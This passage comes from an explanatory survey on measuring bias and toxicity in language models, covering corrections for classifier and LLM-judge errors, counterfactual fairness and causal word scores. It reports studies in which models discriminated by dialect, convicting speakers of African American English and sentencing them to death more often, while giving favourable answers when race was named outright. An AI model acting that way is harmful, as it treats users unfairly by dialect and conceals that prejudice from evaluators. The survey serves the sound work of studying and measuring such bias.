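For group A, the rule gives 11 harmless texts for every toxic one, while minimising the variance directly gives about 35. The ratios differ because the rule uses the measured rate in place of the true one, and false alarms have nearly tripled the measured rate. The rule is designed for judges that are nearly always right, for which the two rates are close.

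In the paper's simulations, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity scored 1,000 answers, and another 200 had human labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors happened to cancel. The corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. In one of the paper's examples with this judge, about 200 human labels were needed to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That precision may be enough to compare win rates near 50%, but not to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%.

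Some studies only need to know whether a rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates on a small human-labelled sample and uses them in a statistical test that controls the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis (type I error).

### Prediction-powered inference

Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, researchers can measure how far the classifier's average is from the human average and subtract the difference. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, or PPI:

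PPI estimate = classifier's mean on all texts − (classifier's mean − human mean on the calibration set)

If the classifier flags 2.8% of the calibration set and people call 1% of it toxic, PPI subtracts 1.8 points from the rate on the full output. A later version, PPI++, gives the classifier a weight λ:

PPI++ estimate = human mean + λ × (classifier's mean on all texts − classifier's mean on the calibration set)

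The human mean comes from the calibration set. The second term adjusts it for luck: if the classifier flags more of the full output than of the calibration set, the calibration set probably contained too few toxic texts. With λ = 1 the estimate is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses the human labels alone. When the full output is much larger than the calibration set, the weight that gives the smallest variance is

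λ = π(1 − π)J / (r(1 − r))

This weight equals the probability that a flagged text is toxic minus the probability that an unflagged text is toxic. After the intervention, it is 0.29 for group A and 0.12 for group B, so PPI++ relies little on the classifier when most of its flags are wrong.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI++ with the best weight has a smaller variance than PPI, and PPI a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. The proof assumes that the calibration set is a random sample of the texts under study. Applying their formulas to the example, with 1,000 human labels in each column and a very large number of classifier scores, gives these standard errors in percentage points:

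| Estimate | A before (true rate 10%) | B before (10%) | A after (1%) | B after (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.59 | 1.02 |
| PPI | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| PPI++ | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

After the intervention, researchers would do better to use human labels alone than to correct the classifier with Rogan–Gladen or PPI. PPI++ still helps a little. Measuring the gap between the groups to within half a percentage point takes about 2,600 human labels per group with PPI++, compared with 3,000 without the classifier. Before the intervention, the classifier was far more useful, and it cut the number of human labels needed for group A by more than half.

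*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also compares its correction with using human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the paper's condition implies that the correction can outperform human labels alone only if both exceed about 85%, or 99% when the true rate is 1%. None of the seven judges it tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

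Simulations by Chen and colleagues support their ranking. With 2,000 texts, 1% to 10% of them labelled by people, PPI++ gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++'s. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using a random tenth of the votes (41 to 49 per pair) as the calibration set. On average, the 90% interval for the share of votes that Claude won was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true share.

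PPI++ can also use the classifier's raw scores, which avoids having to choose a threshold. If the human ratings don't increase linearly with the scores, Chen and colleagues get narrower intervals by fitting a curve that relates the two.

Choosing which texts to label can save more work than changing the estimator. In the example, 29% of flagged texts about group A are toxic after the intervention, but only 0.2% of unflagged ones are. If researchers oversample flagged texts for labeling and weight the results to compensate, they need about 1,150 labels per group for a half-point margin, down from 2,600. Welbl and colleagues sampled and weighted their continuations in a similar way. The sample must still include unflagged texts, because all the toxic texts the classifier missed are among them. But a sample of this size would contain only about two missed toxic texts per group, too few for a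 trustworthy interval, so 1,150 is better treated as a minimum.

When a comparison also needs to account for other factors, such as the topic of the prompt, researchers use a regression, which needs its own correction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated four correction methods. Only their own method worked when the classifier measured the outcome and its errors were related to one of the other variables, as when toxicity errors depend on the group. It fits a model of the classifier's errors together with the regression, using human labels to estimate both.

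### Why old labels can give new errors

Labelling thousands of texts after every intervention is expensive, so researchers may want to reuse the labels they already have. PPI++ does not allow this, because it starts from the mean of the human labels, which describes the texts that people labelled. With labels from before the intervention, when 10% of texts were toxic, and the weights that were best at that time, PPI++ would estimate the later rates as 4.4% for group A and 6.2% for group B, although the true rate is 1% for both.

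Rogan–Gladen can in principle reuse old labels, because it uses them only to estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* confirms by simulation that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration and test sets, while PPI does not. This result requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. A fairness intervention may violate that assumption, because it changes the text the classifier judges.

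Fiedler works out the damage when two models share one calibration set. Suppose the labels come from the old model and the researchers apply them to the new one, whose true rate is π. With a large calibration set, the bias in the new model's corrected rate is

bias = [π × change in sensitivity − (1 − π) × change in specificity] / J of the old model

Each change is the new model's value minus the old model's. In the example, if the classifier's specificity for group A falls from 98% to 96% after the intervention, correcting with the old labels gives a rate of 3.5% instead of the true 1%. If specificity stays the same but sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%, because the intervention removed slurs but left insinuation, the correction gives 0.5%, which makes the intervention look more successful than it was.

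PPI++ has the same problem. Fiedler shows that it gives unbiased estimates with another model's labels only if its weight is 1/J, which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For group A, that weight would be 1.28, more than four times the weight that minimizes variance.

Fiedler tested the methods on two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions. A judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The benchmark's answer key took the place of human labels, so the true accuracies were known. People often reuse labels when they compare a new model with an old one, so the shared calibration set contained only Qwen's answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

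| Method | Biology (true difference 4.8) | Mathematics (true difference 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

No correction formula makes a comparison reliable when the judge is as poor as it was in biology, where it recognised 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction made an already wrong estimate much worse, and its interval did not reflect the problem. PPI++ correctly identified the better model but tripled its lead, and its interval still missed the true value.

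The mathematics result is more worrying in practice, because a researcher might have concluded beforehand that sharing the correction was safe. The judge's J was 0.12 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, but the interval for that difference included zero. According to Fiedler's formula, the mismatch accounts for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the shared correction underestimated Gemma's accuracy. A difference in J that is too small to detect can create a false gap between two models of nearly equal accuracy.

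Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, and the difference between the two J values, as warning signs. When a study measures rare toxicity, specificity itself also needs checking. If sensitivity rises by two points and specificity falls by two, J doesn't change, but group A's corrected rate is 2.6 points too high.

The safest design is therefore to label a fresh random sample for each group before and after the intervention. With two groups and one intervention, this takes four samples, and each further version of the model adds two. Continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts, keeping both models' continuations of a shared prompt together.

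Changing the classifier takes much less work than changing the language model. The human labels describe the texts, so researchers can run a new classifier on the labelled texts and estimate its error rates without more human labelling. Anyone who has stored labelled outputs can replace Perspective this way after it closes.

### Whose judgement the correction follows

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they move the estimate towards the raters' judgements, even when those are wrong. Suppose 1% of the texts about each group are toxic. The raters recognise all of these, but they also label 5% of the harmless texts about group B as toxic, perhaps because they misread a dialect. A perfect correction would then give 1% for group A and about 6% for group B. More labels from the same raters would make the interval for group B narrower without moving it closer to 1%.

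When groups of raters disagree, a study can estimate a separate rate for each group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) does this with a method called perspective-driven inference. A language model rates every text, and a random selection of human raters provides the first labels. A second model uses these labels to predict how far the language model's ratings will be from those of different kinds of rater. The researchers then collect more labels from the groups of raters for which the language model's predicted errors are largest. They apply PPI++ within each group, weighting the labels to account for how likely each was to be collected.

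They tested this on 1,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, using 200 of them as the human labels and repeating the test 20 times. With GPT-5.2's ratings alone, the confidence intervals contained the true average for an age group in only 12% of cases, or 53% when the prompt included examples. Both perspective-driven inference and PPI++ with randomly chosen labels raised this to 95%. With targeted labels, the average error was slightly smaller for raters aged 50 and over (5.2 percentage points, compared with 5.6 with random labels) but larger across all age groups (6.0 compared with 3.9). Correcting the ratings therefore mattered more than how the labels were chosen, and random sampling was better unless the oldest group was the main concern.

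Targeting can help only if the language model is worse at predicting some groups' ratings than others'. Raters aged 50 and over were the hardest to predict for both offensiveness and politeness. On three more datasets, about irony, sarcasm and hate speech, the error rate of gpt-oss-120b varied little between groups of raters. None of the 21 differences tested was significant after correcting for multiple tests. The hate speech dataset had labels from three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people, and the model's labels differed from 15% to 23% of each group's labels, depending on the prompt.

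Groups with equal error rates can need different corrections. The model could disagree with 20% of the Muslim raters' labels because it misses hate that they saw, and with 20% of the other raters' labels because it flags texts that they considered harmless. Its raw rate would then be too low by the Muslim raters' standard and too high by the other raters' standard. Asking the model to answer as a member of a group is no substitute for that group's labels. When Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate offensiveness in the role of each rater, its average error for people aged 50 and over was 28 percentage points, about the same as when the prompt didn't mention the rater.

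## Causal definitions of fairness and what they still need measured

Human labels can correct a classifier's errors, but prompts about different groups often differ in more than the group, and labels can't fix that. Causal definitions of fairness address this problem by considering how a model's output would change if only the group in the prompt changed. Researchers usually still have to measure that change, and a classifier may make different errors on the two outputs.

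### Interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. In a typical fairness test, the variables form a chain:

identity marker (A) → prompt (X) → model output (Y) → classifier score (S)

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Other things also influence these variables, such as the topic of the prompt and the random draws the language model uses to pick its words. Causal models represent these influences as background variables, written U.

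An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. A researcher who writes "Muslim" into every prompt, whatever its topic, is intervening on A. If do(A = a) stands for setting the marker to a, then the average treatment effect (ATE) of changing it from a to b is

ATE = E[S | do(A = b)] − E[S | do(A = a)]

In words, the ATE is the mean change in an outcome when researchers change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

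A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a single case, such as what a model would have written if the prompt had named another group. To work one out for a person, researchers infer the background variables from what happened, change the variable of interest and recalculate the rest. This requires strong assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that this problem does not arise for language models, because researchers can run the same model on both versions of a sentence.

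### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the person's group, X the other observed facts and D the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for every possible decision d and every other group b,

P(D_{A←a} = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D_{A←b} = d | X = x, A = a)

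The subscript A←b means that D is the decision that would have followed if A had been b. Both sides start from the same facts, x and a, so they describe the same person.

Leaving the group out of the decision does not guarantee this kind of fairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. A member of the group with U = 0.5 has X = 1.5, but would have had X = 0.5 in another group. An insurance price based on X would therefore change with the driver's race. A price based on X − A, which equals U, would not, so here the insurer has to use race to be fair.

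Applied directly to a language model, the definition would require every possible text to have the same probability whichever group the prompt named. A model would fail just for repeating the group's name, even politely. Researchers therefore compare a property of the texts, such as toxicity, and need a way to measure it.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define a narrower standard for classifiers, called counterfactual token fairness. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for a text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of texts made by swapping an identity word in x for another. The classifier meets the standard if

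|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x and every x′ in Φ(x)

where ε is the largest difference allowed. An ordinary toxicity classifier that they trained gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. On harmless forum comments of up to ten tokens, its scores differed by an average of 0.14 when they swapped identity words.

Like a template audit, this tests the classifier. In a test of a language model, the swap happens in the prompt and the classifier scores the output, so a difference in scores may come from the language model or the classifier.

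### What matched prompts remove

A confounder is something that affects the outcome and is also associated with the group. Suppose that 8% of a model's continuations are toxic when the prompt is about politics and 2% when it is about sport, whichever group the prompt mentions. In a collection of real prompts, 20% of those about group A and 60% of those about group B are political, and the rest are about sport. The toxic share is then 3.2% for group A and 5.6% for group B, although the group's name has no effect. If researchers put each group's name into the same set of prompts, the gap disappears.

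Two prompts that differ only in a group marker form a counterfactual pair. Using pairs makes an estimate more precise because some prompts lead to far more toxic text than others, and this variation largely cancels within a pair.

The groups can still fare differently when the name has no effect. In the example, people who use the model to write about group B see more toxic text because more of their prompts are political. Measuring that exposure requires prompts like the ones people actually write, with the differences in topic left in.

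### When the marker reaches the classifier

Matched prompts do nothing about the classifier's errors. Suppose the marker has no effect on toxicity, so that the true rate is π for both versions of the prompts. Then

measured effect = difference in sensitivity × π + difference in false positive rate × (1 − π)

This is the earlier formula for the measured gap, with the true gap set to zero. The error is treatment-dependent if the classifier's error rates change with the marker. The error cancels if nothing in the scored text depends on the marker, because the classifier then scores the same kinds of text in both cases. If the output repeats the identity word, the classifier's bias affects the measured gap again.

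For example, suppose a model receives the same prompts about gay and straight people, and 2% of its outputs are toxic in both cases. The classifier catches 80% of the toxic outputs. It wrongly flags 12% of harmless texts that contain "gay" and 2% of all other harmless texts. The measured effect then depends on how often the outputs repeat the word from the prompt:

| Outputs that repeat the word | Flagged, "gay" prompts | Flagged, "straight" prompts | Measured effect |
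|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56% | 3.56% | 0 points |
| 10% | 4.54% | 3.56% | 0.98 points |
| 50% | 8.46% | 3.56% | 4.90 points |
| All | 13.36% | 3.56% | 9.80 points |

The true effect is zero in every row. If researchers score the prompt and the continuation together, every text contains the identity word, so the last row applies. As in the earlier example of a falling mention rate, an intervention could seem to reduce the bias just by making the model repeat the word less often.

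Dialect can have the same effect. Haq and Saldías asked two language models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some instructions stated the user's identity, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others were written in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Completions requested in Singlish scored about 0.016 higher for negative regard, on a scale from 0 to 1, than completions for white users. Haq and Saldías interpret this as less sanitised output. But if some completions picked up features of Singlish, a slight bias in the regard classifier could produce a difference that small.

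Haq and Saldías's results on refusals depend much less on a classifier. They searched the responses for phrases such as "I cannot", and a manual check of 504 responses found no false flags and only two or three missed refusals. Saying that the user was a Black man instead of a white man raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points for one model, while the other never refused. They attribute this to safety filters that react to explicit mentions of identity. But only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, which makes this explanation less certain than the unequal treatment itself.

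### Hiding the identity word from the classifier

Researchers can find out how much of a measured effect comes from the classifier by swapping the identity words in the finished outputs and scoring them again. In the example where half the outputs repeat the identity word, replacing "gay" with "straight" would cut the share flagged from 8.46% to 3.56% without any change to the language model.

A more permanent solution is to make the classifier ignore the word. Garg and colleagues tried replacing every identity word on a list with the same placeholder, a method they call blindness. They also tried counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises the classifier during training if its output changes when an identity word does. The table shows the resulting scores for four harmless sentences:

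| Sentence | Ordinary classifier | Blindness | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Blindness gave the first three sentences identical scores. This satisfies token fairness, which doesn't require the scores to be correct, but at a threshold of 0.5 all three sentences would be false positives. "Christian" was not on the list, so blindness did not apply to it. On a set of such unlisted words, the average difference between swapped versions was 0.091 for the ordinary classifier, 0.090 with blindness and 0.076 with the strongest logit pairing. Both methods therefore work mainly for words the developers listed. They may also miss other clues to the group, such as "church" in "Christians go to church" and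 "temple" in "Jews go to temple".

Making a classifier ignore identity words can also make it miss abuse. The classifier with the strongest logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught, and caught only 20 that the ordinary one missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, the toxicity depended on which group the comment mentioned. A fairness study that used such a classifier could miss insults it was meant to measure.

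Researchers can instead have people label outputs from both versions of the prompts and use those labels to correct each version's measured rate separately. But the raters will also see the identity word or dialect, and Sap and colleagues found that information about a writer's dialect changes people's ratings. The error in human labels can therefore also depend on the treatment.

### Reading the answer from the model itself

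Some studies avoid an outside classifier by giving the model a fixed set of possible answers and recording which one it chooses, or the probability it gives to each. Loss gaps also come directly from a model's probabilities, but the fixed-answer studies measure what the model associates with a group.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers by their language or dialect alone. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. They put each text into prompts such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024),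 defines the association between an adjective w and the dialect as

association = (1/n) Σᵢ ln [ p(w | i-th text in African American English) / p(w | i-th text in standard English) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after a tweet in the dialect and 0.2% after its translation, that pair contributes ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Overusing "lazy" after every text doesn't raise a model's result, because the overuse cancels in the ratio.

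The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all of which are now old. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts mentioned Black people explicitly, its top five were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". The models also had to convict or acquit a defendant with one of the tweets as the only evidence. They convicted in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so only the differences between the dialects are informative.

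Hofmann and colleagues also used this method to study the effect of training on human feedback, which GPT-3.5 had received and GPT-3 had not. They scored the adjectives with existing human ratings from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable). The average for GPT-3.5 was 1.05 when the prompt named Black people but −1.03 when it only contained the dialect. The dialect average for GPT-3 was −1.15, which was not significantly different. A study that used only prompts naming Black people would probably have concluded that the training had worked. Any errors in the human ratings can't alone create a difference between dialects, because an adjective such as "lazy" has the same rating whichever text comes before it.

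### How well the texts match

Even without a classifier, the two texts may differ in more than dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) criticises the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used. The crowd workers who translated the tweets into standard English were told to correct punctuation, expand abbreviations and remove emoticons, which made the translations more formal. Some also removed swear words, against instructions. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more common swear words than its translation. Swearing could itself lead a model to describe the writer as rude or aggressive.

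Hofmann and colleagues also ran their tests on another 2,000 tweets, some in each dialect, that were not translations of each other. The results were broadly the same. Harvey and colleagues suggest that such tweets would make a fairer comparison, because their levels of formality are probably similar. These tweets differ in topic, but neither formality nor topic explains both results. Hofmann and colleagues also found that stereotypes were associated with each of eight individual features of the dialect, such as "finna" for something about to happen. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelt text suggested that the models were not simply reacting to any departure from standard English.

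Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, used more formal texts. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. Ten language models then read a dialect text by one writer and the standard version by another, and assigned each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. Five of the adjectives fitted a stereotype of dialect speakers, such as being uneducated, and five meant the opposite. The bias score is

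bias = share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype + share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite − 1

A score of 1 means that every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means there was no pattern. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated. The score measures how consistent the choices are, so it may exaggerate how strong the association is. A model with only a slight preference could score 1 if that preference decided every choice.

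Typing errors can change how a model judges a text, so the researchers also tested whether the models were treating dialect as badly written German. They altered each word of the standard texts with a probability of 50%, either by changing a letter or by deleting, replacing or adding a word. For every trait except friendliness, all the models showed more bias against the dialect texts than against these noisy ones, so errors alone are unlikely to explain the result. The control would be stronger if the amount of noise matched how far each dialect text departs from standard German, since a dialect may change more than half of the words.

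In a second task, the models wrote short profiles of the two writers and then recommended, for example, which of them should apply for a job as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 for the "uneducated" stereotype, meaning that more than 95% of its decisions followed it. The answers were free text, so Bui and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B, one of the models under test, to extract the decisions. Extracting decisions is much easier than judging toxicity, but it makes the measurement depend on an outside model again. If Gemma resolved unclear recommendations in line with the stereotype, it would inflate the score.

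### Tracing an effect through the model

Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of a language model that produce gender bias. Their outcome is a ratio between the probabilities of two next words. After "The nurse said that", a version of GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect of changing the word as

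total effect = ratio after the change / ratio before the change − 1

which comes to about 93. A large total effect isn't necessarily unfair, because "he" is the expected pronoun for a man. If the model had considered both pronouns equally likely for a nurse, the ratio before the change would have been 1 and the total effect would still have been about 12. The original ratio of 0.14 is the more direct evidence of a stereotype.

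Causal mediation analysis divides the total effect between routes through the model. To measure the direct effect, researchers change "nurse" to "man" but hold one component of the model at the value it had for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they keep "nurse" in the sentence and give the component the value it would have had for "man". Vig and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2's attention heads, which pass information between words. In sentences where "she" or "he" could refer to either of two workers, changing 10 of the 144 heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them. Locating the effect this way could help developers target an intervention, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

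### What these methods give up

Measuring fairness this way leaves out most open-ended text, which is its main drawback. A higher probability for "lazy" is evidence of an association, but a chatbot might never express that association to a user. A model that passes every test with a fixed list of adjectives could also still write demeaning stories. Researchers also need access to the probabilities. OpenAI's interface did not provide them for every adjective, so Hofmann and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of some analyses.

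Harvey and colleagues also object that questions about a tweeter's prison sentence are far from how people use chatbots. They tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions that shoppers might ask, and used a rule-based tool to rewrite the questions in several dialects. Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" correctly from the product page, but responded to "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets. A reader can check such answers against the product page without a toxicity classifier. This approach works for open-ended text only where there is a correct answer, so it would not help with a story or a joke.

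### Whether identity can be changed on its own

Some philosophers and social scientists doubt that these counterfactuals make sense when they concern people. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) criticize modularity, the assumption that researchers can change one causal link in a model without altering the others. They discuss a study of graduate admissions in the 1970s at Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant, and it disappeared within departments. A causal analysis can hold the department fixed and change only the applicant's sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, however, that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a society. If these include expectations about which subjects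 suit women, an analysis that removes those expectations is no longer about sex as a social category.

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) add that the counterfactual person is poorly defined. To decide whether Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina, a researcher must choose which other facts about her stay the same, and different choices can give opposite answers. They want researchers to state these choices and the value judgements behind them.

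*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) responds with backtracking counterfactuals, which do not assume modularity. The causal equations all stay in place, and the analyst works out which background conditions would have had to be different for the person to belong to another group. Garg and colleagues reply more simply that they change words in a text and do not try to change anyone's identity.

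That reply works for experiments on language models, because replacing a word in a prompt is a well-defined action. It also limits the conclusion to the effect of that word. Different markers of the same group can have different effects, so a study of one marker can't establish how a model treats the group in general. In the study by Haq and Saldías, stating that the user was Black increased refusals, but writing the instruction in African American English reduced them. Bui and colleagues found that naming a German dialect usually produced more bias than using it, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found far more negative associations with African American English than with explicit mentions of race.

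The same issue affects the choice of texts. If an employer used a language model to screen applicants' social media posts, the posts would differ in topic as well as dialect, and both could influence the result. Hofmann and colleagues tested matched and unmatched texts partly for this reason.

### When the group should make a difference

A swap can also change a sentence's meaning so that the two versions deserve different scores. Replacing "gay" with "straight" turns the common insult "That's so gay" into "That's so straight", which is not one. Replacing "black" in "black power" produces the slogan "white power". Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. In longer texts, several words may have to change together for the result to make sense, and *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) extends the method to such swaps.

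Garg and colleagues expected fewer asymmetric pairs among harmless comments, so they trained one version of their classifier to give equal scores to swapped versions of harmless comments only. The training also reduced the average score difference between swapped versions of toxic comments, from 0.241 to 0.029, even though some of those differences were probably justified. It had made the classifier treat the identity words themselves as nearly interchangeable.

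Some differences between groups in a language model's answers are useful. For example, a person's sex matters to advice about prostate cancer screening. Kusner and colleagues mention versions of counterfactual fairness that allow a person's group to influence a decision through some causal paths but not others. A researcher could use such a version to allow differences in the medical content of an answer but not in its politeness. The researcher would then need human raters or another classifier to measure politeness separately from content.

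## Scoring words by their causal effect on toxicity

Researchers have also applied counterfactual tests to single words, to separate words that make a text toxic from words that just tend to appear in toxic texts. *Causally Fair Language* (CFL; Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to detoxify language models. Detoxification is known to have a side effect: it can teach a model to avoid the names of groups that people often abuse. CFL is meant to prevent this by penalising words like "stupid" but not words like "Muslim".

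### From a masked word to a score

The method gives each word an average treatment effect (ATE). The treatment is the presence of the word, and the outcome is the toxicity score of the sentence. There are four steps:

1. Take a sentence that contains the word and mask the word.
2. Fill the gap with likely alternatives, using a language model trained to guess missing words.
3. Score all the versions with a toxicity classifier, and subtract the average score of the new sentences from the score of the original.
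4. Do the same for every sentence in the corpus that contains the word, and average the differences.

Let f(s) be the classifier's score for a sentence s, and let s′ be the same sentence with the word w replaced. Then

ATE(w) = average over sentences s containing w of [ f(s) − average over replacements of f(s′) ]

Madhavan and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Gender1 people are stupid", where "Gender1" stands for a gender word. Perspective gives it a toxicity score of 0.92. Replacing "Gender1" with "Gender2" or "Many" gives scores of 0.90 and 0.86, an average of 0.88, so the effect of the gender word is 0.04. Replacing "stupid" with "smart" or "beautiful" gives scores of 0.04 and 0.06, an average of 0.05, so the effect of "stupid" is 0.87.

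Three classifiers for hate, abuse and offence replaced Perspective for the actual word scores. All three were based on HateBERT, a language model retrained to detect abusive language. The sentences came from a Jigsaw competition and a dataset of offensive social media posts. Most identity words scored close to zero. With the hate classifier, "women" had an ATE of 0.11, "Muslim" 0.06, "Black" 0.05 and "African" −0.09. A negative ATE means that the word lowers the score.

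A word's score depends partly on the words that replace it. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, note that BERT guesses a masked word correctly about half the time, which makes predictable words look unimportant. If half the weight in the example fell on "stupid" itself, the word's effect would be about 0.44 instead of 0.87. Madhavan and colleagues' example leaves out the original word, but their formula doesn't require this. When they tested a different model for filling the gaps, the ATE changed by more than 0.2 for only 2% of words. That threshold is loose for identity words, since the ATE of "women" could have doubled without exceeding it.

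### From word scores to a fine-tuned model

The word scores go into a lookup table, from which CFL calculates a score for any sentence in one of two ways:

sum rule: A(s) = Σᵢ ATE(wᵢ)

maximum rule: A(s) = maxᵢ ATE(wᵢ)

Madhavan and colleagues then fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and OPT with 350 million. They took prompts from about 20,000 toxic sentences, had each model write about 25 completions per prompt, and trained it to lower the completions' sentence scores. They alternated this with training on ordinary non-toxic text so that the model stayed fluent. Looking up words takes much less computation than running a classifier on every completion. The finished model also writes as fast as before, at 0.09 seconds per completion for GPT-2, compared with 25 seconds for PPLM.

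Both rules ignore how words combine. Under the maximum rule, "Nobody here is stupid" gets the same score as "Everybody here is stupid", as long as "stupid" is the highest-scoring word in both. Under the sum rule, ten words with an ATE of 0.09 add up to a higher score than "stupid" alone. The sum rule also rewards words with negative scores, so a model could reduce its penalty for an insult by adding "Hispanic", which had a negative ATE with all three classifiers. Neither rule can detect implicit hate made up of harmless words.

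Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) make a similar simplification in *TRACE Back from the Future*, where their later detoxification method fits one weight per word to a classifier's scores. They found that text properties such as toxicity can't be fully broken down into word scores. Their method still outperformed several that use neural classifiers, so a crude sentence score can be good enough to reduce measured toxicity. Fairness between groups is a harder test because it depends on small differences in the scores of particular words.

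### Why a spurious word should score at most 0.25

Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, give a theoretical argument for the method. They call a word spurious if it is associated with toxicity only because of the words it appears with, and prove that a spurious word's ATE is at most 0.25.

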